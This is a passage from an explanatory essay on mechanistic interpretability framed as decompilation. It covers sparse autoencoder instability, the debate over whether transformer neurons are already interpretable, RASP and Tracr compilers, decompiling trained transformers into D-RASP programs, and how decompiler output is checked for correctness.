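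A further step is to group the pieces into mechanisms. In an informal experiment, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, grouping pieces that were important on the same inputs worked better than grouping pieces with similar effects on the output. Mayner had predicted that pieces with similar effects would belong together.

### Units that change with the method

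A decompiler gives the same output each time it runs on the same binary, but retraining an SAE on the same data often produces different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting weights. With 131,000 units in each dictionary, the runs shared only about 30% of their features.

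Each run may find a different part of a true list of features that is longer than any of the dictionaries. If so, a larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add the missing ones. But features also split as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a small dictionary, and three that responded to different kinds of base64 text in a larger one.

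Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined both effects in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Some units in larger dictionaries carried information that smaller dictionaries lacked, while others refined or combined what the smaller dictionaries already had. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions in the first, a unit for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". One would expect such a unit from the toy example, because writing "Einstein" once takes fewer terms than listing three properties.

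SAEs also leave out part of what the network uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction typically leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting the rise in loss on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed in a reply but noted that loss is hard to convert accurately into computing power.

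Readable features also don't prove that the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which SAEs and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. SAEs also do poorly on some practical tests. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay by Chris Potts of Stanford University, notes that they did worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

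Some features don't fit a single direction at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. Numbering the days $k$ from 0 to 6, an idealised version is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Adding two days means rotating by two sevenths of a circle, which also handles the wrap from Sunday to Monday. When the researchers changed the position on the circle, the models' answers to questions about dates changed too, so the models do use the circle to compute. An SAE can describe the circle only as several separate directions, so the researchers had to cluster those directions to find it. Ghidra similarly misrepresented one record in the linked list as a row of unrelated array entries.

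### The case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons mostly hadn't needed untangling in the first place. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. In 2019, he and Olah traced a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that became the standard example of superposition. *Zoom In* (2020) described the circuit, in which a neuron that detected cars was connected to neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it from their combined activity.

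Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. He also knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Another standard example was a neuron that responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage of the essay.

A retraining experiment strengthens the argument. In the original InceptionV1, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for different kinds.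 Under superposition, one would expect the small networks to mix unrelated things instead, for lack of room.

The experiment shows that a network of this size needn't mix unrelated things, but the original network may still have done so. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the original's early layers and split some of its mixed neurons into clearer features. Cammarata explains such mixtures by proposing that neurons grow in branches, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This training history explains a mixture that looks arbitrary. But a reader who knows how two meanings came to share a neuron still can't tell from that which of them is active on a given text.

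For language models, Cammarata's estimates contrast sharply with earlier results. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts that only 5,203 of these explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The audits are preliminary, and he warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single job.

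### Measurements on a language model

A companion paper from November tested the idea more formally. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. A neuron $i$ in one of these MLPs adds to the residual stream

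$$a_i(x)\,w_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smoother relative of ReLU. The weights $g_i$ and $u_i$ determine what the neuron reads, and $w_i$ is the fixed vector it writes. Because $u_i \cdot x$ can be negative, the neuron can either add or subtract this vector.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" according to the circuits involved, tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method splits a neuron into modes much as static single assignment form splits a stack slot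 that a compiler has reused.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast for a topic as specific as Colorado.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage done by removing a neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve. This covered only strong activations.
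- Text written from the descriptions made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The paper acknowledges that some neurons do have unrelated functions. Research from outside Goodfire also supports its argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

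### Replies and recounts

*Media Monitor* reports that Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, while Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression, since the field can explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Cammarata himself said some readers had taken the claims too far.

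*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the anonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), gives a more detailed reply about sparsity. The group tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each has to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

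| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A percentage may exaggerate the trend somewhat, because larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute rise. Even so, a person who understood every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would face hundreds of thousands of relevant ones on each token, just as a long program stays long after its variables are given good names.

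The group also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on whether one counts the shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues had left that expert alone. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, though ranking all the neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai haven't yet checked for this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

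testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. Interpretability is meant to warn of behaviour that nobody has seen before, so it matters which texts the neurons were tested on. The post suggests trying gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that looks clean on ordinary text could do something else there, just as the record REWARDS made of one run missed the types on paths the program didn't take.

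Part of the disagreement may come from confusing polysemanticity with superposition. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, while superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two features as directions at right angles, with no overlap between them, but if those directions are rotated relative to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove superposition, and a model where some neurons each respond to only one feature may still have superposition elsewhere.

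Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that trained transformers short of capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The stream has more need for compression, and overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. VPD, a weight decomposition method, provides some evidence for this view. It found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons, and one would expect more if the layers were computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* challenges evidence from an earlier toy model, which seemed to show such computation by computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. The paper traced the model's advantage to a quirk of the training data, which mixed the inputs together, and found that the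 advantage vanished without this mixing.

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so the stream can't represent each token with a direction at right angles to all the others. If Linsefors is right, neurons are fairly close to a program's registers, and the remaining search for boundaries is mostly in the residual stream.

### Defining a feature by its use

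The TRex tool bases a structural type on what a program does with a value. Interpretability researchers have more often defined features by what activates them. The toy example shows what use can add. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r \cdot x - \tfrac12), \qquad r = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product $r \cdot x$ is $\tfrac12$ when feature 1 or feature 2 is present alone, $-1$ for feature 3 alone, and 1 when features 1 and 2 occur together. The neuron therefore fires only for the pair. If the network contains such a neuron, it uses the pair as a unit, so a dictionary should give the pair its own direction. If the network has no such neuron, the fourth direction is probably an artefact of the SAE's penalty. Cammarata's objection to the car circuit similarly rests on the absence of a later neuron that reads "car" from the dog neurons.

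Several methods already use this kind of evidence. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) separates the meanings of a mixed neuron in an image model by the circuits involved, and Goodfire's modes do the same for language models. Transcoders use it in part, because they are trained to match an MLP layer's output. Weight decomposition goes further and evaluates each piece by how the model's output changes when that piece is removed. An ordinary SAE uses none of it. It has to reproduce a large activation even if no later layer reads it, and it can miss a small one that the model depends on.

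Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret neurons by what they write. Their tool is the J-lens, which estimates how a change in the residual stream would affect the final layer and translates the result into words. As *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains, it applies a matrix of these effects, the Jacobian $J$, followed by the model's last normalisation step and its unembedding matrix:

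$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J\,w_i)$$

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The J-lens shows this connection, while an automated description of the neuron's activations omits it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that the vectors neurons write keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would help an analyst the way a fixed calling convention helps a decompiler.

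Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests the neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did.

A lens that translates effects into words misses signals that don't correspond to any word. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name mainly pass on a position in the sentence, and the vocabulary has no word for "the second name". To describe such a signal by its use, a researcher has to examine the later components that read it. Tigges and colleagues' tracing of later neurons gives a description closer to a structural type, but it takes much more work for each unit.

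### Strength, thresholds and types

Even with a complete list of uses, a direction would behave differently from a typed variable. A direction can be present to any degree, and its meaning can shift with its strength, whereas a value in a program is either a pointer or not, and TIE reports a conflict if the program uses it as both. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its type would have to depend on its activation. Goodfire's descriptions avoid much of this difficulty by focusing on the top and bottom 3% of activations, where most of a neuron's influence lies. TRex also simplifies when it rounds a list of operations up to an ordinary C type, but the operations on its list are facts about the binary.

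Interference also makes readings ambiguous. In the toy example, a reading of $\tfrac12$ for feature 1 could mean that the feature is weakly present, or fully present alongside feature 2. A 64-bit register doesn't have this ambiguity, because writing to another register doesn't change its contents.

Uses are also a matter of degree. In `max`, the comparison reads `%rdi` and `%rsi` and no other general-purpose register. In a transformer, almost every direction in the residual stream has a nonzero dot product with every later neuron's weights. A literal list of uses would include nearly the whole network, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff to make the list useful.

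## Translating whole transformers into programs

A decompiler produces code that someone can read and run, while a circuit lists components and a dictionary lists features. To produce such code from a transformer, researchers need a language whose operations match what the network can do. C is a poor fit because a C program can loop as often as it needs to, while a transformer handles every position of a text at once and has a fixed number of layers.

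### RASP and its compiler

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language for the purpose and called it RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens of the text and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every number, work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Moving information between positions takes two operations that together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. Two lines are enough to reverse a text:

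```text
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0, so the result is "yeh". Another operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position selects instead of averaging their values. If each position selects all the positions with the same letter, the counts for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

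*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each one could return. It then uses a library of hand-made parts to translate each operation into an attention head or a small MLP, assigns the parts to layers, and writes out the matrices. Between RASP and the weights, it uses a lower-level language called Craft, the counterpart of assembly language.

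Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network. The compiled program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x" uses 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one records whether the current character is "x", and one holds the answer. Trained networks rarely keep variables this separate. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions, the networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important remaining ones in overlapping directions.

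Other compilers start from richer languages. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler for a language that can express any computation, though it compiles to a modified transformer.

### Running Tracr backwards

Tracr can compile any number of random programs, so it can supply training data for a neural decompiler. A Cambridge master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), set out to map the weights Tracr produces back to code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and trained a transformer to write each program from its compiled weight matrices.

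On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the decompiler's answers were identical to the original and 73% did the same thing. In one mismatched pair, one program took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with zero. These are equivalent because a count is never negative. As with C, several source programs can fit the same low-level code, so counting exact matches understates how often the decompiler succeeded.

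The method doesn't carry over to ordinary networks. Tracr's weights are mostly zeros, while training produces dense matrices with no obvious structure. Neural decompilers for binaries learn from programs whose source is available, but a trained transformer never had a source program, so nobody can collect pairs of programs and weights to learn from. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile.

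### Networks that training turns into code

Another approach is to restrict the network during training so that it is easy to translate. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) keeps the residual stream divided into named variables. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. Each setting of the query variable matches a single setting of the key variable, and the head copies the value variable from only one position. MLP layers work as lookup tables.

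Ordinary training can't handle an all-or-nothing choice between variables, so a head starts with a blend of them. Training gradually sharpens the blend until a single variable remains. A fixed procedure then converts the network into Python code, which a programmer can step through with a debugger. Friedman and colleagues found that these Transformer Programs did about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting and recognising names in text.

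Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retested the method on nine algorithmic tasks and found that earlier work had overstated its performance by counting correct tokens. On addition, the best program got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. The sharpening step can also reduce accuracy. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.5% of answers right while its choices were still soft, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

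A program for counting repeated values scored perfectly on its test set, but a solver searching for errors found one. Given seven copies of the number 4, the program computed a count of seven but output six. Reading the code made it clear that seven was missing from the program's list of possible outputs because no training example had required it. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values.

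Another error shows how much a readable program can leave unexplained. The task was to list the values in 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 from most to least frequent, which gives 4, 3, 1, but the program answered 4, 4, 1. The Python code is easy to follow until the last step, and it counted the 4s correctly. The last step then scores the possible answers by multiplying each count by weights from a learned table. For the second place, the count of 4s lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 points and the score for 4 by only 1.4, which put 4 ahead.

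*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) tries to narrow the performance gap between such networks and ordinary ones. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to continuous quantities by fitting formulas to the parts of a specially designed network. None of these methods can decompile an existing model, because the constraints must be imposed during training.

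### An exact translation of an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start with transformers they trained in the standard way. Their target language, D-RASP, is closer to the network than RASP is. It begins with two variables, $t_i$ and $p_i$. The vector $t_i$ has a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p_i$ has a 1 in the entry for position $i$ itself and zeros elsewhere.

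`select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. For variables $q$ and $k$ and a matrix $A$, the score of position $s$ as seen from position $i$ is

$$\alpha(i,s) = q_i^\top A\, k_s$$

`aggregate` adds up one or more such scores and uses the total, here also written $\alpha$, to take a weighted average of a variable $w$ over the positions up to $i$:

$$v_i = \sum_{s \le i} a_{i,s}\, w_s, \qquad a_{i,s} = \frac{\exp \alpha(i,s)}{\sum_{s' \le i} \exp \alpha(i,s')}$$

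An elementwise operation applies any function $f$ to the variables at one position:

$$v_i = f(v^{(1)}_i, \dots, v^{(m)}_i)$$

Finally, `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to score the possible next tokens, and the program adds up the scores from all its `project` lines.

To translate a network, Huang and colleagues multiply out its matrices. The residual stream at position $i$ starts as $E t_i + P p_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. A head in the first layer, with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$, scores position $s$ by

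$$
\begin{aligned}
(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K (E t_s + P p_s) ={}& t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_s \\
&+ p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_s
\end{aligned}
$$

Each of the four terms becomes one `select` line. The matrix in the first term has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attends to another. Rotating the residual stream would change $E$, $Q$ and $K$ but not their product, so the translation doesn't require finding the right directions. This works less well after an MLP layer, because the layer's output at first stays in the network's unlabelled dimensions.

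Layer normalisation gets in the way of this expansion. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a GPT-2-style model subtracts the vector's average and divides by its spread. The spread depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of token and position no longer separate. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant $\gamma'$ can take over from the division:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

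If this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program provably gives exactly the same output as the network on every input. In practice, the replacement is an approximation, and its accuracy varies between models.

### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program can be enormous. Each head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the MLP layer then doubles the number of variables if the translation gives each MLP input a separate function. In that case, a layer with $H$ heads multiplies the number of variables by $2(1+H)$. With four heads per layer, the two initial variables become 20 after one layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000 after the next three. The number of lines grows even faster, because each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables.

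Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent character in a text. The translation was 56 lines long for the network with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines long for the network with four such layers.

Lifting also produces long, ugly code to keep it exact, and leaves the simplification for later. But lifted machine code grows roughly in proportion to the binary, while the program here grows exponentially with the number of layers.

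When simplifying a program, a decompiler removes the flags set by `cmpq` only if no later instruction reads them, so the program still does the same thing on every input. Huang and colleagues instead remove a line if the output hardly changes without it. They use trainable gates, much as in edge pruning, and start with connections between whole components. They split only the remaining connections into separate paths, and then into separate pairs of variables, so they never have to generate all 16 million lines. During the same training, they fit the constants that replace layer normalisation.

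They measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the network at every relevant position. They choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

The next step resembles a decompiler's search for familiar code patterns. Huang and colleagues try to replace each matrix with a simple one from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position", and each elementwise function with a candidate such as "keep only the largest entry". The library covered 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. They push the entries of the remaining matrices towards zero and whole numbers. A reader has to interpret the remaining functions by looking at sample inputs and outputs.

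Both networks for the most frequent character shrank to three lines:

```text
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

With no selectors, `aggregate` weights every position equally, so `a1` holds each character's share of the text. The program uses these shares directly as scores, so the most common character gets the highest score.

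### A bracket program line by line

Another task uses `a` for an opening bracket and `b` for a closing one, nested at most four deep. After each symbol, the network has to report which symbols could come next, including the end of the text. From a network with one layer and two heads, Huang and colleagues extracted a four-line program, shown here with clearer names:

```text
1. shares  = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
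2. scores  = element_wise_op(shares)
3. logits  = project(inp=scores, op=(inp==out))
4. allowed = sigmoid(logits)
```

Line 1 computes $s_a$, $s_b$ and $s_0$, the shares of `a`, `b` and the marker that starts every text. The depth, or number of open brackets, is $(s_a - s_b)/s_0$. Dividing by $s_0$ corrects for the length of the text, because the marker occurs exactly once. Without this correction, one open bracket after three symbols would give a different result from one open bracket after thirty-one.

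Line 2 applies the network's MLP, which turns the shares into three scores. Judging by its behaviour on sample inputs, it follows these rules:

- `a` can come next if $s_a - s_b < 4 s_0$, so that fewer than four brackets are open.
- `b` can come next if $s_a > s_b$.
- The text can end if $s_a = s_b$.

Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged. Line 4 turns each of them into a separate yes or no, since more than one symbol may be possible. For a few texts, the steps give:

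| Text so far | Shares of start marker, `a`, `b` | Open brackets | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | `a` or the end |
| `aab` | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | `a` or `b` |
| `aaaa` | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | `b` |
| `aabb` | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0 | `a` or the end |

A C programmer would keep a counter and update it at every symbol, but the transformer has no counter, so it recomputes the depth at each position from all the preceding text.

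The program matched the network on 99% of inputs, but it has two limits that aren't visible in its four lines. Line 2 is still a neural network, because nothing in the library matched it, and the rules are a person's interpretation of its inputs and outputs. The program also can't distinguish `ab` from `ba`, because an average ignores order, so it would accept `ba` as complete. This doesn't affect its results on the test data, which contains only correctly nested texts.

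Networks for other depths had learned messier versions. The program for depth 2 averages `a` and `b` with unequal weights and has to compensate later. The program for depth 12 has 14 lines, and one of its MLP operations partly corrects the errors of another.

### Copying, and how programs differ from circuits

The program for copying a list of different numbers uses two attention steps, each a `select` followed by an `aggregate`. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the network has so far copied 14 and 23. The first step records, at every position, the number that came just before. The second step finds the position whose recorded number is 23, which holds the 6 in the original list, and outputs the 6. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism by hand in language models and called it an induction head.

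Ordinary circuit discovery would connect the output to every position where the 6 might be, and a longer list would need a different circuit. The program has one `aggregate` line for lists of any length. This makes it closer to source code than to a trace, and the same program can describe networks whose parts are arranged differently. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent character, changing only the random seed. After pruning, the networks had seven different graphs but the same program. Retrained sparse autoencoders are much less consistent.

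The programs aren't always so stable. One network that copied lists with repeated numbers had different programs at two points in its training, although it did the task almost perfectly at both. The earlier program matched pairs of numbers using attention alone, and the later one relied on an MLP layer to combine three numbers at a time.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues expected the method to work only on some networks. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) had conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that if a short RASP program solves a task at every length, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones, which is called length generalisation. If the conjecture holds because the network learns the short program, a decompiler should be able to find that program.

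To test this, Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they tried many settings and kept the network that did best on the longer inputs:

| Tasks | Best network handles longer inputs | Tasks in group | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
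| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying texts with only two symbols, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a text contains an even number of 1s. The pattern supports the conjecture and is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary training can produce short RASP-like programs.

The link between generalising and being decompilable is looser than the algorithmic tasks suggest. All five formal-language networks that generalised but could not be decompiled needed their original layer normalisation. One of them handled brackets nested up to three deep without error. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-4 program would solve that task, so a short program exists, even though the method didn't find one in this network. The network may have learned something else, or the assumption about layer normalisation may have kept the method from finding the program.

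Retraining with new seeds produced exceptions to the link between generalising and being decompilable. On the task of copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring numbers repeats, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten generalised, but two could be decompiled.

Networks that don't generalise are hard to decompile partly because the test requires the program to imitate the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including its erratic mistakes on the longer ones. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and required the program to match each network only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled.

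Huang and colleagues regard such failures as a finding about transformers, not a fault of the method. That is reasonable when a network has learned a patchwork of shortcuts, since no short program would describe it. But a failure is evidence of a patchwork only if something else rules out a fault in the method, and the depth-3 brackets show that this can be hard.

### The distance to a language model

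Each network in these experiments learned one artificial task and had at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions. They all used GPT-2's scheme for representing position, in which every position has its own vector, while most recent language models use other schemes. The formula for the number of lines gives more than $10^{32}$ lines for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but nobody knows whether the remaining program would be short enough to read.

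Layer normalisation may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. Huang and colleagues cite other researchers who fine-tuned language models, including the largest version of GPT-2, to work almost as well without it. A program extracted from such a model would describe the fine-tuned version, though, so someone would have to check that the original works the same way.

Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data covers grammar, facts and much else. They think a model is more likely to contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are some evidence for this, but they haven't tested their method on a language model.

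Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, worked with larger models by testing only whether two models use the same algorithm, which is easier than writing the algorithm down. They made variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for a task. If two models share an algorithm, the activations of one model's variants should resemble the other model's activations about as much as they resemble the original's. The score for this comparison runs from 0 to 1.

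The first test used six RASP programs, with 100 transformer versions of each. All six programs check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four do this by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. The score averaged 0.43 for pairs of different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs of a sorting program and a counting program.

On the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, in which the two families solved the task differently. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, a researcher could interpret the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the result to the 2.8-billion-parameter one. But the comparison needs a circuit to start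 from, and even the smaller model is far larger than any network that Huang and colleagues decompiled.

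## Checking that decompiled code is correct

Huang and colleagues accepted a translated program if it agreed with the network on 90% of the test inputs. That standard would be too low for a decompiler, because one wrong comparison in the code can hide the flaw an analyst is looking for. A stricter standard is possible because anyone can run the binary to get the correct output for a given input. Even so, decompiler researchers worked on readability for many years before anyone tested correctness systematically. Zou, Khan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 15 decompilers in *D-Helix* and found only three (Phoenix, DREAM and FoxDec) whose papers or product descriptions mention preserving the program's behaviour. They knew of only one earlier systematic study of decompiler correctness.

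### Six checks on one function

Suppose a program uses this function to check that a message fits in a 64-byte buffer:

```c
int fits(unsigned int len) {
    return len < 64;
}
```

A decompiler recovers it with one mistake, a signed parameter:

```c
int fits(int len) {
    return len < 64;
}
```

The two versions behave the same for every length below $2^{31}$. For lengths of $2^{31}$ or more, the signed version interprets the same 32 bits as $\mathit{len} - 2^{32}$, which is negative and therefore less than 64. So it accepts a length of three billion, which the original rejects. An analyst who trusts the decompiled code would report a security flaw that the program doesn't have.

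There are six main ways to check such output, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Result for `fits` | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The code recompiles | Passes | Any error in behaviour |
| It passes ordinary tests, such as lengths 0, 63, 64 and 1,000 | Passes | Errors on inputs that nobody thought to test |
| It agrees with the original on many generated inputs | Probably fails | Errors on rare inputs |
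| A solver finds no input on which the two differ | Fails | Errors in whatever the solver's model leaves out |
| A proof shows that the two are equivalent | No proof exists | Errors outside the proof's definition of equivalence |
| It recompiles to identical bytes | Fails | Wrong names, and wrong types that don't affect the instructions |

The second and third checks both establish equivalence modulo inputs. Programs $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent modulo a set of inputs $I$ if

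$$P(x) = Q(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in I$$

The mistake in `fits` shows up for half of all 32-bit lengths, so testing with random inputs would soon reveal it. Random testing would probably miss a mistake that affected only one length in four billion.

A solver doesn't have to try the inputs one by one. It searches for values that satisfy a formula, in this case

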